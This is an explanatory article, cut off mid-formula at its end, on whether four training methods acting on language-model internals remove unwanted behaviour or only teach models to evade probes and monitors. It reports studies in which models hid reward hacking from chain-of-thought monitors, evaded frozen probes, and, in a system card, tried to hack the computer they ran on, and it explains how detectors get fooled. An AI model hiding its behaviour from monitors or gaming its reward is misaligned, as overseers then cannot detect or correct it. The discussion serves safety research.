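# Do training methods that act on a model's internal representations avoid obfuscation?

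## What obfuscation is and how the four methods act on a model's internals

In AI safety research, obfuscation is a change in a language model that keeps an unwanted behaviour but makes it harder for a detector to find. It is a concern when developers train a model against interpretability tools, which are used to work out what a neural network is computing from the numbers inside it. If a tool can detect from those numbers that a model is lying or is about to help with a crime, a developer can penalise the model in training whenever the tool does so. The model may then lose the behaviour, or it may keep the behaviour and lose only the sign the tool relied on, so that the tool no longer detects it.

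Four training methods act on a model's internals without scoring the model by a detector's output: representation rerouting (better known as circuit breakers), latent adversarial training, preventative steering with persona vectors, and concept-ablation fine-tuning. Researchers disagree about whether these methods avoid obfuscation or only postpone it. Much of the disagreement is about what exactly each method changes.

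### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes a long list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes in these layers are its activations, and they vary with the text. Its weights are the numbers that determine how each layer turns input into output, and they are the same for every text. Training changes the activations only by changing the weights.

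In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer adds to the list it receives rather than overwriting it. The running total is called the residual stream. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) treats it as a shared channel that all the model's components read from and write to. Researchers can measure how well the stream separates two kinds of text at any depth, and they can also alter the stream.

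The stream at a single token holds thousands of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a vector in that space along which a concept or trait varies. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) repeats the classic example that the step from "women" to "men" is roughly the same vector as the step from "queen" to "king". The usual way to find a direction is to average the activations over texts that show the concept and subtract the average over texts that do not.

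A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a concept or behaviour. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a score *z* = *w* · *h* + *b*, where *h* is the activation, *w* is a learned direction and *b* is a constant, and flags the text when *z* is above zero. Researchers fit a frozen probe before training the model and leave it unchanged. They fit a fresh probe after the model is trained, so it can detect a signal that moved during training.

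A given concept may not have a direction at all. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a strong claim, that networks represent every feature they use as a linear direction, from a weak one, that they represent some features this way. The strong claim looks false, because language models seem to represent the days of the week in a circle. According to the survey, evidence that one feature is linear also doesn't show that another is. A method that acts on one direction may therefore miss part of a concept that the model stores in another shape.

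Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A loss function measures how far the model's output is from the wanted one, and the gradient gives, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. An optimiser repeatedly moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Many different changes to the weights may lower the loss about equally well, and the optimiser tends to reach those that are close to the current weights and lower the loss steeply. So if it is easier to shift a signal than to delete the behaviour behind it, training will shift the signal.

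### The two forms of obfuscation

In activation obfuscation, a model's internal signal moves or fades while its behaviour stays the same. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and harmful text gives (3, 4) while harmless text gives (0, 1). A frozen probe fires when the first number exceeds 2. After some training against this probe, harmful text gives (0, 5), and the later layers use only the second number. The probe no longer fires, but the model answers as it did before. A new probe trained on these activations would detect the harmful text from the second number.

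This happens in real models. When *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used frozen probes as the training signal, activations crossed the probe's boundary but the model kept complying with harmful requests. The objective penalised the probe's score and, on harmless text, drift from the original model, and nothing in it rewarded harmful answers. The harmful behaviour survived because moving the activations was enough to lower the loss. So a model can obfuscate without a motive, and "evade" and "hide", the standard words in this literature, describe the result of optimisation without implying that the model intends anything.

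The other form is policy obfuscation, in which the model changes what it writes so that the detector does not flag it. (In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule a system uses to pick its output.) This is possible because detectors rarely track only what they are meant to track. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) compares a lie detector's readings on different answers to the same question. The readings depend heavily on whether the answer is true, but they also depend on features of the wording that tend to accompany lies, enough that a person can write a false answer that the detector misses. This is a single hand-picked example, but an optimiser with thousands of attempts may also find such answers.

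Both forms can occur in the same model. In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner (2025) rewarded models for harmful answers that a probe missed. The trained models produced certain tokens much more often than before, which is a change of policy. Their activations also differed from the original model's, even when the researchers ran both models on identical text. This check separates the two forms, because a lower probe score on the same text means the activations have changed, while a drop that appears only on text the trained model writes itself comes from its wording. Because the experiment rewarded harmful answers directly, Gupta and Jenner present it as a stress test of probes. It shows that such evasion is possible, but not how often ordinary training would produce it.

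The developer wants removal rather than obfuscation. Removal means that the model no longer has the behaviour or the process behind it. Concealment means that the model still has it somewhere the chosen test does not measure. Concealment is relative to a test. For example, the model that gives (0, 5) conceals its signal from the frozen probe but not from a fresh one. A test can expose concealment but can never quite prove removal, because a better test may still find something.

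A kind of concealment may even be the normal result of fine-tuning. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) collects evidence that fine-tuning largely suppresses unwanted capabilities rather than removing them, and cites a comparison of its effect to a "wrapper" around a stable core. A method that acts on internals should therefore be compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and it can be an improvement without being perfect.

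### Evasion by the model and evasion by an attacker

In the cases so far, training changed the model's weights, and the model then evaded the detector on ordinary inputs. "Obfuscation" also refers to attacks on a finished model, in which an outsider leaves the weights fixed and searches for an input that gets harmful output past the model's defences. These inputs are called jailbreaks. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into wrappers, which embed the harmful request in a template, and rewrites, which rephrase it. Stronger attackers use gradients to search for a string of odd-looking tokens to append, or write the opening words of the model's answer themselves and let the model continue.

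Evidence about one kind of evasion is not automatically evidence about the other. A model that withstands every known jailbreak has passed a test of how hard it is to reach the harmful behaviour from outside, with the weights fixed. That test doesn't show what would happen if training continued and an optimiser could change the model's internals. Failed attacks are weak evidence even about jailbreaks. As Gupta and Jenner point out, text comes in discrete tokens, so an input that defeats a monitor may exist and still be very hard to find. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* acknowledges that its own jailbreak tests cannot establish security, because the attacks were not adaptive, meaning that they were not designed against that particular defence.

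A successful attack is more informative. If some prompt brings back the harmful answers, training did not remove the model's ability to produce them. This shows concealment in the plain sense defined above, but it does not show that training created a new hiding place, since the old wrapper would give the same result.

An attacker who fine-tunes a copy of the weights is a middle case. The weights change, as they do in training, but an adversary chooses the objective. Such an attack is a reasonable test of how deeply a behaviour is buried, but it doesn't reliably show what a developer's own training run would do.

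Studies of the four methods test for different things, so their results shouldn't be compared as though they measured the same quantity. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested its method against outside attackers. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) aimed for robustness to anything that might differ between development and use, such as new jailbreaks or trojans, which are hidden triggers that someone planted in the training data. Work on preventative steering and concept ablation mostly examines what a model learned from a bad dataset.

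### The four methods

Representation rerouting makes a copy of a model and trains a small set of extra weights in the copy. The training pushes the copy's activations on harmful text to become orthogonal (at right angles) to the original's, and keeps its activations on harmless text close to the original's. Zou and colleagues reason that a model has to pass through certain internal states to produce a harmful answer, however the attacker obtained it, so a model that can no longer enter those states cannot finish the answer.

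At each step of latent adversarial training, an optimiser searches for a small addition to the activations, within a fixed size limit, that makes the model behave badly. The model is then trained to behave well with that addition in place. Casper and colleagues search for additions that cause any departure from the desired output, while Sheshadri and colleagues search for ones that produce a specific harmful answer. The additions are meant to bring out failures that no one has found an input for; nobody expects a real attacker to tamper with activations in this way.

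Preventative steering uses a persona vector, which is the mean activation on text that shows a trait, such as malice or sycophancy, minus the mean activation on text that shows its opposite. Researchers add a multiple of this vector to the residual stream while the model trains on data that show the trait, and remove it after training. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) adds the vector at a single layer and at every token. The rationale, according to *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026), is that the vector already supplies the trait, so training doesn't have to encode it in the weights. Steering at inference, by contrast, subtracts the vector whenever the model is used.

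Concept-ablation fine-tuning does nearly the reverse, removing the unwanted concept from the activations during fine-tuning and restoring it afterwards. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes choosing directions that represent the concept, then subtracting the part of the activation along them at each chosen layer, so that neither the model's computation nor the gradient passing back through it can use those directions. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) uses a version that ablates at only one layer, halfway up the model.

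The original method chooses the directions by comparing the model's activations before and after an ordinary fine-tuning run and looking for the components of the difference that represent the concept. It can also use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses each activation as a few active features out of a very large number. Either way, a person or another model has to read examples and judge which components to use. In their own tests, Riché and colleagues instead took the directions from a separate adapter they had trained on the unwanted trait alone.

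In the two-number model, let the activation be (3, 4) and the concept's direction (1, 0). Steering with strength 2 gives (5, 4), and ablation gives (0, 4). Latent adversarial training with a bound of 1 searches the points within distance 1 of (3, 4) and trains on the worst one. The point (−4, 3) meets the rerouting objective because it is at right angles to the original activation. If training rotated every harmful activation by the same quarter-turn, it would fully meet that objective without losing any information, which is why the debate exists. Experiments would have to show whether the later layers could still use the rotated activations.

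| Method | What it changes in training | Does the change stay at use? | Do the training data push towards the unwanted behaviour? | What evasion would require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | The loss, which gains a term on activations | Yes: the new weights move the activations on harmful text | No: harmful text is present, but the loss does not reward writing it | Harmful processing that runs on activations unlike the original ones |
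| Latent adversarial training | The activations, by bounded additions that the search finds | No: the additions go and only the trained weights remain | No: the additions push that way, while the training target is good behaviour | Harmful processing that the search does not reach, because of its layer, size or kind |
| Preventative steering | The activations, by a fixed vector, and through them the gradient | No: researchers take the vector away | Yes | Learning the trait in a form that the vector does not supply |
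| Concept-ablation fine-tuning | The activations and the gradient, by projection | No: researchers restore the directions | Yes, or towards a narrow habit that can spread into it | Encoding the concept outside the chosen directions, or at layers without ablation |

The methods differ most in the training data column. Rerouting and latent adversarial training suppress harmful behaviour the model already has. None of their training examples reward that behaviour, so evasion would come from existing mechanisms that the training failed to reach. Preventative steering and concept ablation shape what the model learns from new data, which reward the trait, or something close to it, at every step. This could make evasion harder to prevent, but if the method leaves an easier and harmless way to fit the data, the optimiser may take that instead. The two groups overlap somewhat, since Grant and colleagues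 also try preventative steering on models that show the trait from the start.

A fair test of a method that shapes learning must show more than the absence of the bad trait. Riché and colleagues note that setting the learning rate to zero would also keep the trait from appearing, because the model would learn nothing. They therefore use data that show a wanted and an unwanted trait together, and check whether the model learns the wanted trait without the unwanted one. Tests of rerouting and latent adversarial training must similarly check that the model stays useful on harmless requests, since a model that could no longer answer anything would also fail to answer harmful requests.

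What counts as "pressure" also differs between methods. It may be the number of training steps and the strength of the penalty, the effort and knowledge of an attacker, or the amount of later fine-tuning that the result survives. A result that looks like removal under light pressure may turn out to be concealment under heavier pressure. For each of the four methods, we therefore need to know whether the result is removal or concealment, and how much pressure it has been tested under.

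## The case that acting on internals only postpones evasion

The view that these methods only postpone evasion grew out of a warning about detectors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the warning in 2022 in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. He argued that training against a detector of bad thoughts pushes a model partly towards better thoughts and partly towards bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In his words, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He did not claim that such training does no good, and he did not estimate how the pressure divides.

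He gives reasons elsewhere on the list for expecting the hidden part to matter. He wrote that developers have no general way to give a system a chosen inner property or to verify that it is there. They can only apply a loss function to what they can observe, which may look good even if the system has bad aims. He also expected that training against an early, harmless version of treachery in a toy setting would produce "local patches", which would fail once the system became far more capable and its thinking changed.

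In 2025, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz turned the warning into a rule, which Steven Byrnes quotes in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). If a model produces an output X by some method M, and a developer can study M with an interpretability technique T, the rule is to train only on X, never on M or T. Mowshowitz calls training on T "the most forbidden technique" because developers use T to detect misbehavior, and training on T teaches the model to defeat it.

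Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a reason why a bad thought would survive the penalty in *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their view, a capable AI with preferences unlike ours would get more of what it wants by subverting its operators. This advantage is a fact about the AI's situation, and the general skills that let it spot other advantages would also let it spot this one. They think it is far easier to train such a system to fool a monitoring tool than to have good preferences.

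### The argument premise by premise

Put in a form that does not depend on the model having any aims, the argument runs:

1. The training rewards the unwanted behaviour, or the model already has it.
2. The tool that guides the training covers only some of the ways in which the model could represent the behaviour or carry it out.
3. Training can move the behaviour to a way that the tool does not cover, and this is easier than removing the behaviour.
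4. Therefore training against the tool leaves the behaviour in place and removes the sign of it.

In *The Story So Far* (2026), a guide to interpretability methods, Scott Alexander imagines a developer who wants a hiring model that cannot consider race, and who penalises the model during training whenever a probe detects the concept. The concept still helps the model predict text about race, so training also rewards the model for keeping it. The model can lower the penalty and keep the concept by storing it in another direction, where the probe doesn't detect it.

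Alexander argues that coverage will be incomplete because a probe depends on the examples its makers thought of. A model may have one representation of cats in biology, another of cats as pets and a third of cats as metaphor. Suppressing the first leaves the other two, and trying to suppress every substitute also damages neighbouring concepts. He suspects that by the time the model has lost 90 per cent of its ability to think about cats, it may be useless for anything else. He offers no measurement for that figure, but there is a real trade-off between broader coverage and the model's other abilities.

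Some defenders of training on internals also accept that training finds the uncovered part. Tom McGrath, a co-founder of the interpretability company Goodfire, agrees that gradient descent will get around any attempt to block what the loss function rewards, according to a summary of his views in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*. Neel Nanda, another defender, writes in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) that any intervention during training risks being broken by gradient descent, including adding steering vectors and ablating concept directions.

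A toy model makes the interaction of the premises easier to see. Let *t* be the strength of the behaviour and *v* its visibility to the tool, each between 0 and 1, so that the tool reads *v* × *t*. The task pays *r* per unit of behaviour and the developer charges a penalty *λ* per unit of the reading, which makes the loss

*L* = *λvt* − *rt*.

Gradient descent changes the behaviour, *t*, at the rate *r* − *λv* and its visibility, *v*, at the rate −*λt*. Visibility therefore falls as long as any behaviour is left, but the behaviour falls only while *v* is above *r*/*λ*.

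With *r* = 1, *λ* = 2 and both quantities starting at 1, the behaviour weakens to about 0.87 as visibility falls to one half. Then the reward outweighs the penalty, and the behaviour is back at full strength when visibility reaches zero. A developer watching only the tool would see steady progress throughout. If the task pays nothing (*r* = 0), behaviour and visibility shrink together towards zero, which is the simplest form of Yudkowsky's mixed pressure.

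The toy model assumes that hiding has no downside and is exactly as easy as stopping. In a real network either could be easier, and hiding was easier in the frozen-probe experiment described earlier.

### From detectors to mechanisms

Taken literally, Mowshowitz's rule forbids all four methods, since each intervenes on M. But his reason for the rule applies directly only when the reading of T is part of the training objective, so that changing the reading is enough to satisfy the objective. Extending the argument to all four methods requires showing that something in each one functions as the detector.

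The case is easiest to make for representation rerouting. Its loss penalizes similarity between the new and old activations on harmful text, and rotating those activations by 90 degrees would lower that similarity without removing any information. The model has many such rotations available, because in a 4,000-dimensional space the vectors at right angles to a given activation span 3,999 dimensions. But the analogy to obfuscation is incomplete, because no term in the loss rewards the later layers for using the rotated activations.

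Latent adversarial training fits the pattern less well. The model lowers its loss by producing good output while an optimiser pushes its activations towards bad output, and merely moving an internal signal would not help it do that. The search also starts afresh at every step, so it can still find a weakness that shifts within the permitted region. The premise about coverage still applies, because training does not directly push the model to repair failures outside the region searched. Yudkowsky's remark about local patches describes this worry better than his remark about detectors, because the worry is that the repair is narrow, which can be true even if nothing is hidden.

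In preventative steering, the persona vector may supply only part of the shift needed to fit the data. Suppose that fitting the data requires a shift of (2, 1) in the two-number model from the previous section, and the vector supplies (2, 0). Training must then write the missing (0, 1) into the weights, where it stays after researchers remove the vector. Alexander makes a related objection to keeping a "calm" vector switched on permanently. The vector captures calm under one limited definition, so a model with an incentive to lash out would learn to do it calmly. His example concerns steering a model in use, but preventative steering has the same gap between a trait and the vector named after it.

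That gap also affects concept-ablation fine-tuning. If researchers project out (1, 0) and the data still reward the concept, the optimiser can learn to represent it along (0, 1). Whether this happens depends on how well the chosen directions cover the concept, and the tools for choosing them have a mixed record. Alexander reports that different teams using sparse autoencoders on the same model got different sets of features, and that a feature that seemed to stand for God could turn out to respond to vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection.

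Even an accurate label may mislead researchers about what a feature does. Alexander describes a case from the system card (the safety report published with a model) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. While investigating cases in which the model tried to hack the computer it ran on, researchers suppressed its features for security risks and unsafe code, and the model became more aggressive. On Alexander's account, it had been using those features to recognise dangerous steps and hold back. In another test, Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of being under evaluation, and some kinds of misbehaviour rose modestly. Alexander points out that this proves the suppression did something, but not whether it removed 1 per cent of the concept or all of it. Both interventions were on a finished model, but they bear on training because a developer who ablates directions during fine-tuning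 relies on the same kinds of label.

Sceptics conclude that these methods target whatever part of the computation the tool happened to find, and that "mechanism" is too generous a word for it. A commenter makes this point in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a 2026 discussion thread about a proposal similar to concept ablation. Goodfire's *Intentional Design* describes using interpretability to work out what data would teach a model, and then intervening to change what it learns. Another participant wondered whether splitting the gradient into meaningful components, and applying only the chosen ones, avoids the classic problem. The commenter replied that it would do so only if developers could identify and correctly interpret every component, because otherwise the selection pressure would go into the components they had not understood.

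*Deep Deceptiveness* goes further, arguing that there may be no mechanism of deception to find. On its account, a general problem-solver deceives its operators because deception serves its objectives, and it can get there by combining steps that don't look deceptive individually. If that is right, ablating a deception direction would remove the model's representation of deception but not its ability to deceive. The argument is strongest for long-range scheming by a very capable system. It is weaker for a chatbot that gives instructions for making a weapon, because the dangerous content has to appear in the answer and the model has to compute it somewhere. It is also weaker for flattery learned from a few thousand examples, which may well have a compact representation.

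### Where the argument is weakest

The commenter's standard of knowing every component is too strict. Incomplete coverage leaves some route to a bad trait open, but training won't necessarily take it. Gradient descent favours easy routes over well-hidden ones, so an ablation that blocks the easy ways of learning the trait might be enough if the model can also fit the data by learning something harmless that is easier to learn than the remaining bad options. Nanda's reply relies on this possibility.

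The argument also assumes that something keeps pushing the model towards the behaviour. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* illustrates this with a story about evolution. A robot measures anger from activity in the amygdala, a brain region, and removes the angriest half of humanity whenever the population passes a million. Over many generations, evolution rebuilds anger in a region the robot does not measure. If the robot acts once and evolution then stops, the people who remain really are less angry. The essay concludes that developers could safely train on interpretability tools once, as long as they do no capabilities training during or after it.

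The inference is too quick. The robot chooses among people as they are, whereas gradient descent changes the model at each of thousands of steps, and the signal can move at any of them. That is how harmful answers could survive training against the frozen probe even though nothing rewarded them. Still, the story is relevant to rerouting and latent adversarial training, because their training data do not reward harmful behaviour. A sustained push towards it would have to come later, from further fine-tuning or from an attacker. It is fair to describe evasion as "postponed" in these cases, but the prediction depends on somebody applying that later pressure.

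Neither Yudkowsky nor Mowshowitz says how much pressure is enough, and the toy model shows why that matters. If the behaviour starts at 0.3 instead of 1, with the same reward and penalty as before, it disappears while its visibility is still 0.9 and does not return. So even when the task rewards a behaviour and hiding it carries no penalty, training can remove it if the intervention comes while the behaviour is weak. Training also removes the behaviour, from any starting point, if the tool is good enough to keep visibility from ever falling below *r*/*λ*. Byrnes accepts the warning for language models but makes an exception for tools so robust that bad thoughts cannot escape detection, though he thinks such tools are unlikely.

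Yudkowsky also applies this argument to outputs. He says that people who reward answers that look good select partly for good answers and partly for answers that fool them. Developers train on outputs anyway. Mowshowitz treats internals differently because he wants to keep them for checking the model, which is a separate question from whether training on them works.

Sceptics don't specify how much training it takes to produce evasion, which makes their view hard to refute. If a method shows no evasion after a thousand steps, they can say that ten thousand would have produced it. But they do predict a trend, which can be tested. Apparent removal of a bad trait should give way to concealment as developers lengthen the run, strengthen the reward for the trait or fine-tune the model further afterwards. A method that held up as all of these increased would count against the view, provided the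 sceptics had said beforehand how far the increase needed to go.

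## The case that some methods avoid evasion, and its conditions

Few defenders of training on internals deny that gradient descent can defeat a detector, but they claim that whether it does depends on how the developer uses the internals. They also think some goals are hard to state without using internals. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gives two examples in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*: whether a model acted for the right reasons, and whether it behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. Scoring outputs can't settle either question, since a model with bad aims could produce the same outputs as a good one.

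Five arguments support the claim, and they need quite different things to be true.

### One representation behind many attacks

Zou and colleagues presented circuit breakers as an alternative to two older defences. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but attackers often bypass it. Adversarial training counters specific attacks but leaves the model vulnerable to others. Both defences have to work against the endless variety of prompts an attacker can write.

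Attacks may vary much less in the internal states they produce than in their prompts. If every harmful answer depends on the same internal states, whatever the prompt, a developer who changes those states also defends against attacks that no one has thought of yet. Zou and colleagues claim that their method works against "powerful unseen attacks", including images designed to elicit harmful text, and that it makes AI agents under attack take fewer harmful actions.

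This works only if the model cannot produce harmful answers without entering the states that training changed. An attacker who obtains the answer in pieces, each harmless by itself, may never put the model into those states. The harmful training texts must also be varied enough that the change generalizes to states reached only by new attacks. Finally, the later layers must be unable to use the new activations. The loss does not guarantee this, because the quarter-turn described earlier would satisfy it and leave the activations usable. Even if all these conditions hold, the conclusion applies only to attackers who don't change the weights, for example by further training.

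### Not fighting backpropagation

In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026), Tom McGrath argues that many ways of using interpretability in training fail because they push against what the model is learning through gradient descent. He says developers should instead change what the model learns from the data. He calls this principle "not fighting backprop", after backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradient.

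His example is a text that does basic maths in the voice of a pirate. Ordinary training on many such texts teaches both the maths and the pirate talk. To see what one text would teach, McGrath uses a sparse autoencoder. Each of its features *i* has a direction *d*ᵢ and, at each token *t*, a strength *f*ᵢ(*t*). If *g*(*t*) is the gradient in the residual stream at that token, the feature's score is the average over all tokens of

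*f*ᵢ(*t*) × (*d*ᵢ · *g*(*t*)).

The scores estimate how much training on the text would affect each feature. For the pirate text, the affected features include encouraging language and transitional phrases beginning with "So", neither of which anyone meant to teach.

The obvious next step is to project the pirate directions out of the gradient, but McGrath reports that the model routes around the projection. A small calculation shows why. Suppose the data demand one unit of a trait, the weights can supply it in two ways, *w* and *u*, and a steering vector supplies an amount *s*. The loss is

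*L* = ½(*w* + *u* + *s* − 1)²,

and *w* and *u* both start at zero. If the developer blocks *w* and uses no steering, the gradient still pushes *u* upwards until it reaches 1, and the model has learned the trait by the other route. If the vector supplies the whole unit, so that *s* = 1, the gradient on both routes is zero. The weights learn nothing of the trait, and none of it is left when the developer takes the vector away.

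Preventative steering therefore fits McGrath's principle well, provided that the vector supplies everything needed to fit the data. It's less clear whether concept-ablation fine-tuning fits. McGrath lists both methods among the work that inspired his team, but concept ablation projects directions out, as his failed example does. It goes further than that example because it removes the concept from the model's computation as well as from the gradient. In the calculation above, though, this would still close only *w* and leave *u* open. Ablation can succeed only if the model can fit the data without the trait, and we can't tell from McGrath's argument when that is possible.

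A developer can also use interpretability to change the training data. One reply to *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a March 2026 LessWrong post by williawa, describes how this might work for reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The developer watches an internal measure of reward hacking but never trains on it. When the measure rises, the developer finds the tasks the model has learned to cheat on, fixes them, and restarts from a copy of the model saved before the cheating began. The model could still learn a form of cheating that the measure misses, but mostly by chance, since training never rewards it for lowering the measure. The repeated restarts do select for unnoticed cheating, though much more weakly than a penalty would. Similarly, Goodfire's *Large Language Models* reports using probes to identify the training examples that caused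 a harmful behaviour. Removing those examples reduced the behaviour by 63 per cent without hurting performance.

All of this requires tools that can identify what a model would learn from a piece of data. McGrath acknowledges that many representations have curved shapes that current tools don't capture, that the meaning of a model's components can drift during training, and that long reinforcement-learning episodes contain a great deal to interpret. So far, his team's techniques can shape "relatively simple behaviors". He expects the best early results with broad character traits such as helpfulness or caution, which preventative steering also targets. He says algorithms exist for learning the maths without the pirate talk, but he doesn't specify them.

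Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it invites companies that are training or fine-tuning models to work with it and stands to gain if they believe that training on internals is safe. Critics worry that its customers will include the leading AI companies. Nanda doubts this, because those companies could build the techniques themselves. McGrath calls the proposed ways of keeping an independent check on such models hypothetical, and says that they need extensive testing before anyone uses them in a frontier training run. Goodfire's commercial interest doesn't make his argument wrong, but it is a reason to give its results less weight until others repeat them.

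### The easiest path for gradient descent

Nanda adds a condition missing from McGrath's argument. He thinks gradient descent generally takes the path of least resistance, so an intervention has to be very robust if breaking it is the only way for the model to do well on the task. If the model can also do well by learning something the developer wants, breaking the intervention only has to be harder than learning that, which Nanda calls "a much lower bar".

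He has in mind cases like emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, becomes malicious in general. Two lessons would fit such data: "write insecure code here" and "be malicious". If, for example, the narrow lesson takes 5 units of change to the weights and the general one takes 3, ordinary training will favour the general one. An intervention that adds more than 2 units to the change needed for the general lesson will make training favour the narrow one, even if enough optimisation could still get around the intervention. If the narrow lesson were not available, an extra 2 units would only delay the model becoming malicious.

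The choice is less clear-cut than the numbers make it look. Gradient descent moves in whatever direction lowers the loss now, without comparing finished solutions to pick the best, so the model may learn some of each lesson. The outcome also depends on how well the wanted lesson fits the data. If it fits completely, the gradient disappears and further training adds no pressure towards malice. If it leaves a small error that malice would remove, the pressure continues throughout training. An intervention that holds for a thousand steps could then fail after ten thousand, as the sceptics predict.

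Nanda's evidence is the original paper on concept-ablation fine-tuning, which he co-wrote, and he says only that the method seems to work "somewhat". A disputed experiment on a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) suggests that whether a model finds it easier to behave honestly or to hide its cheating depends on details of the set-up. OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever a monitor found signs of reward hacking in its reasoning, and the model learned to cheat without revealing it there. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an April 2026 review of the debate, reports Josh Levy's objection that the researchers did not show the monitor the model's actions. The model could therefore avoid the penalty by changing its written reasoning while still cheating in its code. Levy suggested that if the monitor had read both, solving the task honestly might have been easier than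 hiding. This is only a conjecture about that experiment, but if it is right, a developer might be able to change the outcome without making any single detector perfect.

Nanda also objects that sceptics hold training on internals to a stricter standard than training on outputs. All training optimises the model against some proxy for good behaviour. Developers already reward outputs that look good, and he sees no fundamental reason why outputs should be acceptable targets and internals forbidden. Some sceptics object to both. According to the April review, the alignment researcher John Wentworth also condemns training on human ratings of outputs.

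Bronson Schoen, replying to Nanda, argues that training on internals should be treated differently from training on behaviour. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought and the internals. If a developer trains on the internals and the bad behaviour disappears, there is nothing else left to check. Nanda answers that "internals" covers many different tools, and that making one unreliable doesn't necessarily make the others unreliable. This answer is about auditing, and it can be correct even if the training fails to remove the behaviour.

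Nanda expects that if a developer fits a new probe every hundred steps and trains against each in turn, the model will end up with representations that no probe can easily read. He thinks a fresh probe would probably still work after training against a single frozen one. None of the four methods requires repeatedly refitting a probe. Latent adversarial training comes closest because it searches for a new perturbation at every step, but it searches for perturbations that produce bad output, not for a readable signal.

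### Keeping the reward away from what the tool reads

Steven Byrnes agrees with the sceptics about today's language models. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* concerns a different design, a brain-like system with separate beliefs and desires. The belief part models the world and learns from its prediction errors. The desire part learns from reward and gives each thought or plan a score, roughly a weighted sum of the activations in the belief part. An interpretability tool reads the beliefs, and its reading affects the reward. Since the reward updates only the desires, it creates no gradient that would push the beliefs into a form the tool misreads.

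His model for this is human compassion. People feel bad when they believe that a distant friend is suffering, so he infers that some innate part of the brain's reward system responds to what they believe. He doesn't think the arrangement is very robust even in people, who can understand that someone is suffering without being moved by it.

On 13 February 2026, Byrnes added a footnote admitting that he had oversimplified. Suppose a deception probe feeds into the reward, and the belief part already contains two plans, one that deceives and triggers the probe and one that deceives without triggering it. The reward would not create the second plan, but it would reinforce that plan if the system happened to try it. The reward might also reinforce a partial version of the plan, leading the system to the full version step by step. Byrnes still considers the design much less obviously doomed than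 training a language model on a probe, because the reward cannot directly rewrite the beliefs.

Language models have no such division, since the same weights do both jobs, but a weaker version of the idea still applies. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* contrasts two ways of using a probe for reward hacking. If the developer adds the score of a linear probe, *z* = *w* · *h* + *b*, to the loss, the gradient with respect to the activation *h* is a multiple of *w*. This gives the optimiser an exact direction in which to move the activation, and a slight rotation is much easier than rebuilding the circuits behind the cheating. If the developer instead adds the score to the reward in reinforcement learning, no gradient passes through the probe, and training only makes the choices in high-reward attempts more likely.

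In williawa's example, a model makes 32 attempts at a task and the probe flags 16 of them as reward hacking. If the probe is accurate, nearly all of the other 16 are honest, so training mainly reinforces honest work. This argument is convincing for the first batch but less so for later ones. Suppose that one of the 16 unflagged attempts is a cheat that the probe missed, that cheating always earns the task reward, and that honest attempts earn it a quarter of the time. The undetected cheat then earns four times as much reward per attempt as honest work, so its share of attempts will grow unless honest work improves. williawa accepts that the argument probably fails if a superintelligence is reasoning about how to defeat the probe.

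The post proposes judging each set-up by how much misalignment it removes for a given loss of interpretability. It ranks the set-ups from worst to best: passing gradients through the probe, putting the probe's score in the reward, running the probe on a frozen copy of the model as Goodfire does, and Byrnes's separation, which is hard to achieve in a language model.

On this ranking, representation rerouting looks risky because its loss is computed directly from the activations and its gradient passes straight into them. The other three methods fall largely outside the ranking. Latent adversarial training scores outputs, while preventative steering and concept ablation apply vectors chosen in advance. Their losses don't include a measurement of the activations that the model could lower by disguising them. They therefore avoid the failure Byrnes describes, but they can still fail by leaving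 open another route to the unwanted behavior.

### The cost of disguise and the strength of the reward

According to another argument on LessWrong, the danger depends on how much a model can disguise a feature without damaging its computation, and on how strongly training rewards the feature. For example, a capable model might avoid being shut down because staying on helps with almost any goal. Training strongly rewards this behaviour and a linear probe is easy to fool, so training against the probe is unlikely to work. A tool might do better if it tracked structure that the model cannot do without, and if the developer used it early in training to steer the model away from a bad habit that it did not need.

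The toy model of the previous section can include both quantities. It assumed that hiding was free. Now let *κ* be the cost of disguising one unit of behaviour. With behaviour *t*, visibility *v*, penalty *λ* and reward *r* as before, the loss becomes

*L* = *λvt* + *κ*(1 − *v*)*t* − *rt*.

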